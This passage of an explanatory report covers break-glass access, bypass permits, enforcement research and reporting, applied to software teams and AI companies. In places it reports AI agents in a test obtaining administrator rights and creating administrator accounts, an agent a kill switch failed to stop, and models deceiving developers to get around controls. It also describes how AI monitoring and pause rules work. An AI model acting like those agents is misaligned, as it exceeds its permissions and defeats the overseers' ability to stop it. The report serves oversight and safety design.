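| Cloudflare | No, staff were allowed to use the fast route | One, less than three weeks earlier |
| OpenAI | No known rule required staff to stop | Two, in late May and on 27 June, before the restart of 7 July |
| Anthropic's reviewers | No, they were allowed to dismiss flags | "Some cases", without a count |

The sequence of events at OpenAI comes closest to drift, because staff let the work continue after signs of trouble in May and again in June. But different people seem to have handled each sign, and nothing published shows that those who responded in June relied on May having ended well. A group can ignore several warnings without lowering its standard if each person is seeing the problem for the first time. Those people need to pass the information on, while a group that has lowered its standard already has the information and needs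 someone to challenge its interpretation.

The companies have records that could distinguish the two. OpenAI could count how many alerts its on-call staff closed that summer without stopping a run, and check whether they investigated later alerts less thoroughly. xAI could compare every change to Grok's instructions with its review records. Amazon could list the times an agent changed a live system without a second approval and nothing went wrong.

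## Exception procedures that keep a bypass rare and visible

A company can count its bypasses only if they leave a record, and engineers have little reason to leave one if it means admitting they broke a rule. Many organisations therefore have an official procedure for bypassing a gate in an emergency, so that engineers can do it without breaking a rule. The procedure has to be quick enough for an emergency, but not so convenient that people use it every day.

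### Too hard or too easy

The night engineer could not repair the service before morning without breaking a rule, and once she had broken it, it was safest for her to say nothing. Her manager therefore never learned that the rule doesn't work at night, and the next engineer on call will face the same choice.

Barrett and colleagues similarly expect that engineers will test on the live system and bypass its controls if their company doesn't give them a safe place to test. CNCF, a foundation that hosts widely used open-source server software, advises companies to supply approved AI tools, because a blanket ban tends to make staff hide the ones they use. Both claims are based on practitioners' judgement rather than measurement.

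Hidden workarounds also make real attacks harder to spot. According to another chapter from Google, when people get round a faulty mechanism during normal work, their behaviour can look like an attack. Security staff then waste time on false alarms, or learn to ignore them.

An exception that is easy to get causes the opposite problem. If an ordinary review takes four hours and an emergency flag takes ten seconds, an engineer with a small fix has an incentive to call it an emergency. Waits of that length are realistic. LinearB's *AI in software development*, which draws on 8.1 million pull requests, reports that pull requests from AI agents wait 17.6 hours for a review to begin, compared with 3.4 hours for unassisted work. LinearB sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has an interest in publicizing such delays.

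The best way to reduce demand for the emergency route may therefore be to speed up the normal one. In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who work in software, advises making the regular process fast and reliable enough to use for emergencies too. Engineers would then need the emergency route only in the remaining cases, such as when nobody who can approve a change is awake.

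An exception procedure should take little effort before the repair and more afterwards. Spending half an hour the next day explaining a bypass is worthwhile if the bypass ended an outage, but not if it only avoided a twenty-minute review.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access takes its name from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Barrett and colleagues describe two situations that call for it. In one, the system that grants permissions has failed, perhaps after a bad update, and blocks everyone, including the people who could repair it. In the other, permissions work normally but the everyday tools can't make a needed repair. The chapter discusses the parts of the procedure separately, but together they form five steps.

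First, the engineer gives a reason, preferably an incident or support ticket number. A computer can check that the number belongs to a real incident involving the service she wants to change, but it can do little to verify a reason such as "urgent fix". The check works better if only the monitoring system or a person can open an incident, so that an AI agent can't invent one.

The access should then be as narrow as the repair allows. Barrett and colleagues would generally limit break-glass access to the reliability engineers who are responsible for the service and, for some failures, also to a few physically secured rooms. A command that does one thing, such as restoring the previous version, is safer than an open session in which the engineer can run any command. It is also easier to check later, since the log of an open session may show only that she started it. If she does need an open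 session, the company can route it through a guarded machine that reaches only the relevant servers and require a colleague to approve each command.

Next, the access should expire automatically. The night engineer's administrator rights are permanent, so she could use them to skip review on any afternoon. If the rights started and ended with her on-call shift, she would have to ask again to use them outside it. CNCF warns about an agent that receives full control of a group of servers "temporarily" to investigate an alert. Without an expiry time, the agent keeps that control until somebody remembers to remove it.

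The fourth step is to alert other people as soon as anyone uses the access. If someone has stolen an engineer's password, this alert may be the first sign. Engineers are also less likely to use the access for convenience if they know colleagues will see the alert.

Finally, somebody reviews the emergency actions. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team do this at its weekly meeting, covering the past week's on-call shift. Teammates know the work well enough to notice if a colleague keeps opening something she doesn't need. If several people need emergency access for the same task, the team should probably build a safe everyday tool for it. But teammates may also be lenient with a friend, and one team can't see patterns across several teams. Google therefore has a central group that looks for break-ins across the company.

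Teams should also test the emergency route regularly. An engineer who discovers during an outage that the route doesn't work will probably improvise another way past the gate.

Barrett and colleagues write from Google's experience and give no figures on whether the procedure reduces bypasses or outages. They also warn that where a company doesn't value careful checking, reviews can become a formality and emergency access can become routine. This could happen even to a team that follows all five steps.

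### Bypass permits in chemical plants

Chemical plants use safety instrumented systems, which combine sensors, a controller and valves to shut a process down automatically when it becomes dangerous. Staff sometimes have to disable part of a system to test a sensor or start up a unit. The trade site Instrumentation Tools defines a safety bypass as temporarily disabling a device so that it won't do the job it was designed for. The international standard IEC 61511 sets the conditions for a bypass.

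Schneider Electric, which sells safety systems, quotes the main requirements in a guide. A plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazards analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before and during the bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. The plant must also train them to use the bypass switches correctly.

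A bypass permit puts these conditions on a form that someone in authority signs. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* sets out the sequence, from risk assessment and substitute protection to the bypass, its time limit and the return to service. For example, a pressure sensor that can shut down a reactor might need two hours of repair. The permit could require an operator to watch a separate gauge, with authority to stop the reactor, and allow four hours for the work. After the repair, a second person would test that the sensor can shut the reactor down again, because a disabled sensor looks the same as a working one while the pressure is normal.

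Marszal stresses in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast* that nobody may leave a device in bypass forever. The risk grows with the length of the bypass. If a plant needs a particular shutdown once in ten years on average, the chance of needing it is about 1 in 22,000 during a four-hour bypass and about 1 in 20 during a six-month bypass. The substitute for the device also gets weaker, because an operator can watch a gauge closely for two hours but not for six months.

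The main thing the permit adds to break-glass access is substitute protection. Barrett and colleagues mention extra controls for risky repairs, but the standard makes them a condition of continuing to run. The permit also takes longer to arrange, so it suits planned maintenance better than an outage at night. With a permit system at the Sterigenics plant, the request to skip the flushing might have gone to a senior engineer who knew that gas remained in the chamber. The requirement is based on the agreed judgement of specialists, not on a comparison of plants with and without permits.

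### Workarounds in nuclear plants

Some departures from the intended way of working last too long to be handled by an emergency procedure. In a nuclear plant, an operator workaround is a task staff have to do by hand because equipment doesn't work as designed, such as opening a valve whose motor has failed. Everyone may know about the workaround and accept it. Plants keep lists of their workarounds and clear them by repairing the equipment.

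In an inspection procedure, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told inspectors to check whether a workaround made it harder for operators to follow emergency procedures. It also told them to review, twice a year, the cumulative effect of all the workarounds at a plant.

The cumulative review can reveal dangers that reviewers miss when they approve each exception separately. Three valves might each take an operator five minutes to open by hand. If an emergency procedure allows ten minutes and only one operator is free, that operator can open any one of the valves in time, but opening all three would take fifteen minutes. Software teams also accumulate workarounds. An on-call guide might tell engineers to restart one server by hand, ignore a certain alarm and switch off an unreliable test before each release. Each instruction may have had a good reason, but an engineer has to remember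 all of them during an outage.

The number of workarounds alone can mislead, since ten trivial ones may matter less than one that disables an emergency pump. The NRC procedure therefore focused on workarounds that posed a significant risk. It was an instruction rather than a study, so it can't show whether plants with fewer workarounds have fewer accidents.

### The night outage with an exception procedure

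The night engineer's team could combine these practices. The times and limits below are only an illustration.

| Time | What happens | What the record shows | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | The monitoring system opens an incident and wakes the engineer | Incident number and start of the outage | The engineer |
| 3:20 | She requests emergency access, quoting the number | Her name, the reason, the service and a four-hour limit | The service's owner and the security team, who receive an alert |
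| 3:25 | She installs the fix on 1% of servers, and on the rest ten minutes later | The exact code and the error rate | The colleague who reviews the fix |
| 7:20 | Her access expires | A test showing that the system again refuses unapproved changes | The security team |
| 10:00 | A colleague reads the fix | An approval or a correction | The service team |
| Thursday | The team discusses the week's exceptions | A decision, with a name and a deadline | The team and its manager |

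Releasing the fix to a few servers first substitutes for the missing review. It won't catch every fault that a reviewer would, but it limits the damage while nobody else is awake. The colleague who reads the fix at ten in the morning can't undo overnight harm, but can remove a hidden defect before it affects more customers.

At the Thursday meeting, the team can keep the exception from becoming routine. If the reason is "no approver available" three weeks in a row, the team could put a second person on call or change the rule. If the team only notes the reason each week, the exception has become the normal way to make repairs at night, even though each use is fully recorded.

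If the engineer gives the repair to an AI agent, CNCF and Amazon would both have the agent act under its own identity. For agents that change live systems on their own, CNCF recommends exceptional approval, time-limited access, continuous monitoring and a kill switch.

CNCF also wants no route to the live system that skips the gate. Taken literally, this would rule out break-glass access for people too, and the night engineer would again have no approved emergency route. A compromise would be to let the agent prepare the fix but have the engineer open the emergency route herself, from a device the agent can't reach.

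### What approval costs

A gate takes time even when everybody obeys it. In an invented example, a team makes 1,000 changes a year, and one in 500 has a serious defect that a reviewer would catch. At 20 minutes a review, the team spends about 333 hours to prevent two failures, or 167 hours for each. The team then adds a half-hour sign-off from a senior engineer, a measure Amazon reportedly planned for some AI-assisted changes. If the sign-off catches one further defect in 5,000 changes, it takes 2,500 hours to prevent each extra failure. A second gate can therefore take far more time than the first for each failure it prevents.

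DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), that year's *State of DevOps* report, looked for such drawbacks in a survey of people who work in software. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group for delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that such approval went with fewer failed changes. It recommended that a teammate review each change instead, supported by automatic tests. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so explaining the process may help even if the rules stay the same.

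These are correlations in what people reported about their own workplaces. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, so failures may lead to heavy approval rather than result from it. The performance groups are also partly based on speed, which slow approval reduces almost by definition. One sentence in the report, read literally, says earlier research linked heavy approval to fewer failures, but this contradicts the rest of the passage and is probably a slip.

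The finding on failed changes has another weakness. DORA also found that extra approvals go with larger, less frequent releases and higher failure rates. It now defines the failure rate as a share of deployments, and if the 2019 respondents counted the same way, larger releases would raise the rate even if the number of defects stayed the same.

If one change in 50 causes a failure, a team that releases changes one at a time has a failure rate of 2%. A second team has a slow approval process that catches half the defects, but it releases changes in bundles of ten. About 9.6% of its releases fail (1 − 0.99^10), almost five times the first team's rate. Yet over 1,000 changes, the second team has about ten failed releases and the first has twenty. Heavy approval could therefore look harmful in the survey even while it prevents failures. However, when a large release fails, engineers take longer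 to find which change caused the failure.

DORA's newest annual report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), sorted nearly 5,000 survey respondents into seven groups. It describes 17% of them as "constrained by process", meaning that their systems were stable but they reported much friction and burnout and produced little of value. The label is DORA's interpretation, since the measures behind the grouping covered friction, burnout and performance but did not directly cover approvals.

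The 2025 survey also associates AI use with faster delivery and less stable software. DORA will not run the survey in 2026, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026), but it did publish a separate report that year on the returns from AI. That report warns that when AI speeds up coding, later stages such as testing and change approval become bottlenecks, according to a summary in the Japanese trade press, @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). Teams also report pressure on reviews in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

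In 2019, DORA recommended replacing approval by an outside board with review by a teammate, but that review now contributes to delays itself. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier*, DORA's lead counts code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders need to get past (Harvey, 2026). Switching from a board to a teammate saves less time if the teammate has thirty changes waiting.

### Failures that nobody can undo

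DORA's surveys mostly concern software changes that a team can undo. Slow approval may be justified for actions that could do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of customers' records, publishing their passwords, or causing a chemical plant to release toxic gas.

The night engineer's choice shows why. Suppose her hurried fix has a 1 in 50 chance of a serious defect that a reviewer would catch, and waiting for her colleagues to wake up would prolong the outage by six hours. Skipping review then does less harm on average unless the defect would do more harm than 300 hours of outage (6 × 50). A faulty line that she can remove in minutes would do far less harm than that, but she should wait if the fix might erase the customer database, which could do more.

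Waking a colleague who needs 15 minutes to reach a screen reduces the threshold from 300 hours to 12.5 hours. Having a second person on call therefore makes review worthwhile for many more repairs, including some the team would otherwise have been right to exempt.

The emergency route should therefore depend on what a change could destroy. Barrett and colleagues recommend classifying access by the damage it could do. DORA also advises against treating all changes alike, because that leaves reviewers less attention for the risky ones. A team might let an engineer restore an earlier version alone at night, but require two people for any command that deletes data, even during an outage. The second person should know the system because, as DORA points out, members of a distant board may not understand what a change will do.

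Some teams can avoid the dilemma by making the action reversible. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, a mistaken deletion is only a nuisance and the fast route is much safer. A plant with a pressurised reactor cannot do this, so the standard requires substitute protection before anyone disables a safeguard.

### Indicators for a team to watch

A team with an exception procedure can check its records to see whether exceptions are becoming routine. No single indicator in those records is proof, because each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

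| Indicator | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses per hundred changes | The emergency route has become normal | An unusual number of outages |
| Repeats by the same person | A personal habit | That person is on call most often |
| Repeats for the same reason | A faulty gate or too few approvers | People pick the first reason on the list |
| Age of open exceptions | A temporary measure has become permanent | The repair has a date but needs a part |
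| Waiting time for ordinary approval | Growing pressure to bypass | A few large changes that need careful reading |
| Changes with neither approval nor exception | Hidden bypasses | A fault in the log |

The last indicator, unexplained changes, shows how far to trust the others. To calculate it, the team compares everything running on the live system with its lists of approvals and exceptions. If a manager rewards low numbers of exceptions, engineers may stop recording them, so a fall in recorded exceptions is good news only if unexplained changes have not risen.

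Small bypass counts also vary by chance. A team that makes 100 changes a month and averages three bypasses will see six or more in about one month a year, even if its underlying rate stays the same. Quarterly figures are steadier, and dividing each person's bypasses by the number of shifts they worked makes comparisons between colleagues fairer.

Each renewal of an exception should count as a new exception and need a signature from someone other than the person who benefits. Counting renewals this way would have drawn attention to the launch constraint that Mulloy waived for six shuttle flights in a row. DORA suggests measuring time spent waiting for approval, the share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes that need a person's approval, and how confident team members are of getting a change through on time. That confidence might fall before people start bypassing the gate.

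The case for these indicators, and for break-glass access, bypass permits and workaround reviews, rests on professional judgement. Survey data support lighter approval, but they show only correlations. A large company could produce better evidence by giving half its teams, chosen at random, emergency access that expires automatically. After six months, serious outages would probably be too rare to compare, but unexplained changes to the live system might be common enough.

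## Enforcement, reporting and the authority to stop work

A team that finds unexplained changes on its live system could severely punish a few of the engineers responsible, or catch nearly every bypass and respond mildly. Experiments mostly favour the frequent, mild response, but it works only on bypasses that someone can detect, and it is unfair to engineers who had no practical way to follow the rule.

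### Frequent checks and severe penalties

In a 2021 paper in the journal PNAS, Kinneret Teodorescu of the Technion in Israel and her colleagues compared a policy of frequent inspections and small fines with one of rare inspections and large fines. Across four studies, 816 students and online participants repeatedly had the chance to gain by breaking a rule. The average fine per violation was the same under both policies.

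Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence*, an article from the university's supporters, recommends frequent mild punishments because people broke the rule less when inspections were frequent than when they were rare. The difference was largest among people who broke the rule most when nobody enforced it. It remained when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance, but disappeared when inspections were moderately likely instead of rare.

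An invented example shows why the two policies can feel so different. Suppose skipping a review saves an engineer 20 minutes. Company A looks into one unapproved change in four and makes the engineer spend two hours explaining it. Company B looks into one in 100 and imposes a penalty equivalent to 50 hours of work. At both companies the penalty averages 30 minutes per bypass, which is more than the time saved. But an engineer who judges by her last five bypasses has a 76% chance of remembering a penalty at company A, and only a 5% chance at company B.

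Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*, used a game for groups of four to test this reliance on small samples. A reckless choice won 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise. A responsible choice won nothing, and was safe only if all four players were responsible. Players chose responsibly 9% of the time, even when the researchers protected responsible players from the others' recklessness. When the researchers instead deducted 1.2 points for every reckless choice, players chose responsibly 85% of the time.

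In another version, players who made a reckless choice lost 1.2 points 95% of the time and earned a 24-point bonus otherwise. On average this slightly rewarded recklessness, yet players still chose responsibly 60% of the time. They seem to have responded more to how often recklessness lost them points than to its overall effect on their score.

### Punishing the first offences

A manager who can't follow up every bypass can still concentrate on the first ones. Suppose ten engineers could each save 20 minutes a week by skipping review, and their manager has time to question one of them each week, for 30 minutes. If all ten skip review and the manager picks one at random, each loses an average of three minutes and saves 20, so they keep skipping it. But if only one engineer skips review, the manager will certainly question her, and she loses more time than she saves. Either habit, skipping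 review or doing it, can therefore persist once all ten engineers share it.

Erev, Ingram and colleagues propose announcing that the first offenders will always face a penalty (*Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, 2010). Nobody then wants to be the first to break the rule, even if the penalty is small.

In one experiment, 80 students played in groups of four for 200 rounds. One button always gave 1 point. The other broke the rule and gave 3 points, or nothing if the computer punished the choice. In some groups, the computer punished one randomly chosen violator each round, and students broke the rule in 67% of their choices. In the others, it punished each of the group's first 200 violations, and students broke the rule in 8% of their choices. These groups broke the rule 56 times on average, so they received far fewer punishments than the groups with random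 enforcement, which each received more than 190.

Nobody told the students there was a rule, so the experiment shows how people learn from penalties but can't show whether engineers would resent them.

Erev and colleagues also ran a field study in seven university courses, each of which held its final exam in two rooms. Proctors normally drew up a seating plan as soon as the exam began, which distracted them from watching the students. In one randomly chosen room per course, they waited 50 minutes before drawing it up, so they were free to respond to early cheating with a look or a quiet warning. In all seven courses, students in that room thought less cheating had gone on than students in the other room did. If the delay made no difference, this would happen about once in 128 times. The students' impressions may differ from how much cheating there was.

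The researchers' simulations suggest that early punishment works only if the enforcer detects a good share of violations. They raised the fine as detection became less likely, to keep the average fine per violation the same.

| Chance of detecting a violation | Fine when detected | Violation rate with random punishment | Violation rate with early punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 60% | 54% |
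| 30% | 10 points | 62% | 29% |
| 70% | 4.3 points | 77% | 16% |
| 90% | 3.3 points | 80% | 11% |

Early punishment could discourage engineers from making changes without approval, because a software team can nearly always detect such changes. It would probably do much less to stop reviewers from approving changes they haven't read.

### Lottery tickets in factories

Erev (2018), in *מערכות טכנולוגיות, הסתברות לחרטה ואכיפה ידידותית*, describes a factory version of gentle enforcement. Researchers first met the workers, presented the main safety problems and asked whether they wanted to try to improve. Each worker received 100 tickets for a lottery with a very small chance of a prize. A supervisor who saw someone break a safety rule, such as working without goggles, took away one ticket. Erev reports that most workers in 11 Israeli factories gladly agreed to try, and that the method improved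 safety.

A ticket was worth almost nothing, so the threat of losing money can hardly explain the result. Erev attributes it to regret. In one of his laboratory problems, a risky option wins one shekel 90% of the time and loses ten otherwise, while the safe option wins nothing. Someone who chooses the safe option finds nine times out of ten that the risky one would have paid more. Similarly, a worker who puts on goggles usually finds that nothing would have hit his eyes. But if the supervisor is watching, a worker without goggles has something to regret almost every time.

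Erev measured the use of protective equipment before and after the scheme began, so the study can't separate the effect of the tickets from the effect of the meetings or of supervisors paying more attention. The workers had also agreed to the scheme, so a company that imposed it might get a worse response.

Supervisors can also influence safety without penalties. In a randomised field study, Zohar and Polachek (2014) asked seven to nine of each supervisor's workers what the supervisor had said about safety and productivity when they last spoke. Supervisors in one group received two individual feedback sessions based on the answers, and the others received none. Questionnaires before and after the 12-week programme showed significant changes in safety climate and behaviour.

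Asking staff how seriously they take a danger is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Schurr, Rodensky and Erev (2014), in *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior*, found that rare events influence people's evaluations more than their decisions. So an engineer who has been through one severe outage may sincerely call review essential and still skip it.

### Roads, mines and restaurants

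Speed cameras provide better evidence from outside the laboratory. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used the driving histories of more than a million cars. One of their methods compares drivers just above and just below a cut-off for punishment, who should otherwise be similar. After a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and reoffending by 70%. Higher fines had little further effect.

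Mines show a similar pattern. Using American data from 2004 to 2009, Gmeiner and Gmeiner, in *Regulation enforcement*, found that mines did not become safer when penalties rose and inspection rates stayed the same, but accidents fell significantly when inspections also increased. Penalties were already higher by then, so the extra inspections might not have worked as well with the old fines.

A research review described in the safety magazine ISHN found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries, but only limited or mixed evidence that the threat of them does.

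More inspections don't always improve compliance. *Restaurant Inspection Frequency and Food Safety Compliance* (Newbold, McKeary and colleagues, 2008) compared high-risk food premises in Hamilton, Ontario, that were randomly assigned three, four or five inspections a year, and found no significant difference in compliance, possibly because even five visits are very few. A kitchen open 300 days a year would see an inspector on 1% of days with three visits and 1.7% with five, so a cook who leaves meat out is very unlikely to be caught either way.

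A company that can't follow up every bypass immediately can still tell the engineer right away that somebody has noticed. *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement* (Perry, Erev and Haruvy, 2002) proposes a cheaper substitute for immediate punishment, a "bad lottery" in which the offender immediately learns that the authorities have spotted the violation. A software team could send an automatic message within seconds of an unapproved change, saying that the team may discuss it on Thursday.

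### Expecting to bend the rules

Penalizing people for breaking a rule assumes that they could have followed it if they wanted to. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist then at Leiden University, and his colleagues studied rule-bending among oil and gas workers in research sponsored by Shell. They found that workers were more likely to bend rules if they expected to have to do so to get the job done, or if they felt competent to work without following every procedure. Poor planning of the work and seeing opportunities for shortcuts also predicted violations.

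Staff who expect to break a rule may be right. On the night engineer's team, anyone on call knows before the shift starts that a serious outage will force her to break the two-person rule. Fining her afterwards doesn't provide a second person. A manager could instead ask at the start of each project which rules the staff expect to break, while there is still time to change the schedule or the rule.

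Feeling competent is harder to deal with, because teams want skilled engineers to be confident. It also differs from experience. In the Dutch hospitals described earlier, nurses with more than two years' experience used workarounds no more often than newer nurses. An engineer who feels sure of her code may be right, but review protects against mistakes she can't see.

Hudson's research relied on workers' own accounts, so some may have excused their existing violations by saying they expected to have to break the rules. The research supports looking for rules that are impossible to follow before punishing people, but it doesn't show how much violations would fall if managers removed those rules.

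### Just culture

Engineers who expect punishment may hide their bypasses, which makes enforcement harder. Just culture is an attempt to keep people accountable without making them afraid to report. In the version the American safety consultant David Marx popularised in hospitals, managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who consciously disregarded a serious danger.

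If an engineer types the wrong machine's name, her software team could treat it as a slip and change the tool to ask for the name twice. If she often skips review at noon because everyone does, her manager should coach her and look at why the habit arose. Discipline would be appropriate if she disabled the log to hide a change she knew might erase customers' records. James Reason suggests asking whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same in her place. If so, punishing her is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

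Denmark provides some of the best-known evidence that protection encourages reporting. In 2001 it introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers, with protection from punishment for most mistakes, and the number of reports rose many times over within a year. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer.

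The evidence on just culture is less encouraging in American hospitals, where Marc Edwards found little sign in 2018 that its wide adoption had made staff less afraid of blame. Managers may announce the policy and still punish people after a bad outcome. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments make this plausible, since participants judged a manager much more harshly for a failure than for a near miss. An engineer whose bypass causes an outage may therefore seem reckless, while a colleague who did the same thing without harm receives coaching or no response.

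Many protections also exclude deliberate violations. American aviation regulators waive penalties for pilots who promptly report certain violations to a confidential system run by NASA, but only if the violation was inadvertent. A pilot who chose to skip a check would not qualify. A company that copied this limit would receive reports of errors but few reports of deliberate bypasses.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

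An engineer who reports a danger also needs somebody with the authority to act on it. On 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since connected its monitors of models' written reasoning to a system that pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

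Under this rule, staff need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. A responder who is unsure can pause the test because nobody has shown that it is safe, and she no longer has to persuade a research team that its work is dangerous. If the alert turns out to be false, she has still followed the rule.

Suppose that teams receive 100 such pages in a year, of which five are real, and clear 60 of the false ones within half an hour. They would pause 40 times, 35 of them unnecessarily. If each pause loses one day and a break-in loses 100, as assumed earlier, preventing one break-in would save more time than all the unnecessary pauses lose. But the 35 lost days would give researchers an incentive to accept weak evidence that an alert is false, and research teams are among those who decide whether it is.

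The June alert was true, and the responders knew its cause, so the new rule, read literally, would have required a pause. But a team could argue that "false" includes real activity that the test explains. OpenAI's promised escalation criteria could settle the question.

The deadline is also long compared with how quickly the agents act. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, so an hour could pass before a pause. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights at 20:15 and had created two administrator accounts by 20:37. A pause an hour later could have limited what they did with the accounts, but would have come too late to stop them creating the accounts. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

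### Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, says the company fixes safety problems only after they appear. His essay mentions the Hugging Face intrusion, and Tom's Hardware reports that it also cites a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. If that account is right, the authority to stop work is of limited use unless staff also test that the stop mechanism works.

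Robinson wants AI companies to learn from safety experts in nuclear power and aviation, where several independent safeguards protect against a single human or mechanical failure. He argues that OpenAI and its competitors use far less redundancy, although losing control of an AI system could do more harm than a reactor meltdown. He says he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible.

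The aviation and nuclear power industries learned many of their own lessons after disasters, so AI companies are not unusual in reacting to failure. Robinson's stronger point is that AI companies could apply these existing lessons before they have disasters of their own. The 30-minute rule partly supports him, since OpenAI adopted it only after an intrusion, but the rule could also stop kinds of incident that the company has not yet seen.

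The Tom's Hardware article includes no reply from OpenAI to the essay. OpenAI's August report, which predates the essay, says that the company wants to take a more cautious approach to early signals, and that an internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee its safety work. The existence of these bodies does not address Robinson's complaint that the company acts too late.

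### Whether outsiders would detect a bypass

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at advanced AI developers. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

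Protected reporting is the outside check most likely to reveal a bypass that did no harm, because a colleague may know something that isn't in the logs. But somebody must notice the bypass, think it serious enough to report and trust the protection. If an engineer skipped a safety test required by her company's published safety framework, the law might protect a colleague who works on such risks and reports it. The law probably wouldn't cover an ordinary code change made without a second approval, and many of the staff who saw the change probably wouldn't be protected either.

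SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it defines involve actual harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by the harm they cause.

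Incident reporting would therefore miss the night engineer's bypass, and nearly every other bypass that ended well. It could reveal a bypass that led to a reportable incident, but only if the company investigated the staff's behavior as well as the model's. Regulators who rely on these reports will have the same biased sample as accident investigators.

Independent audits could find bypasses before they do harm. Illinois is reportedly set to require large AI developers to undergo them from 2028 under SB 315. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies promised to "self-police" under a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, that agreement includes an external auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court.

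Whether an audit detects a bypass depends on what the auditor examines. The outside auditors who passed the Gulfstream operator in 2012 never watched a flight, so they did not catch the pilots who almost never completed a required check. An auditor who only reads an AI company's written procedures could miss a bypass in the same way.

Checking a small sample of changes may not reveal that engineers are skipping approvals. If 50 of a company's 100,000 changes in a year skipped a required approval, an auditor who examines 500 at random has only a 22% chance of finding any of them. Comparing every change with the approval records would find all 50 if the records are complete and the auditor can see the live system. It would still miss changes that a colleague approved without reading, so the auditor would also have to ask reviewers what they had checked and whether they felt free to refuse.
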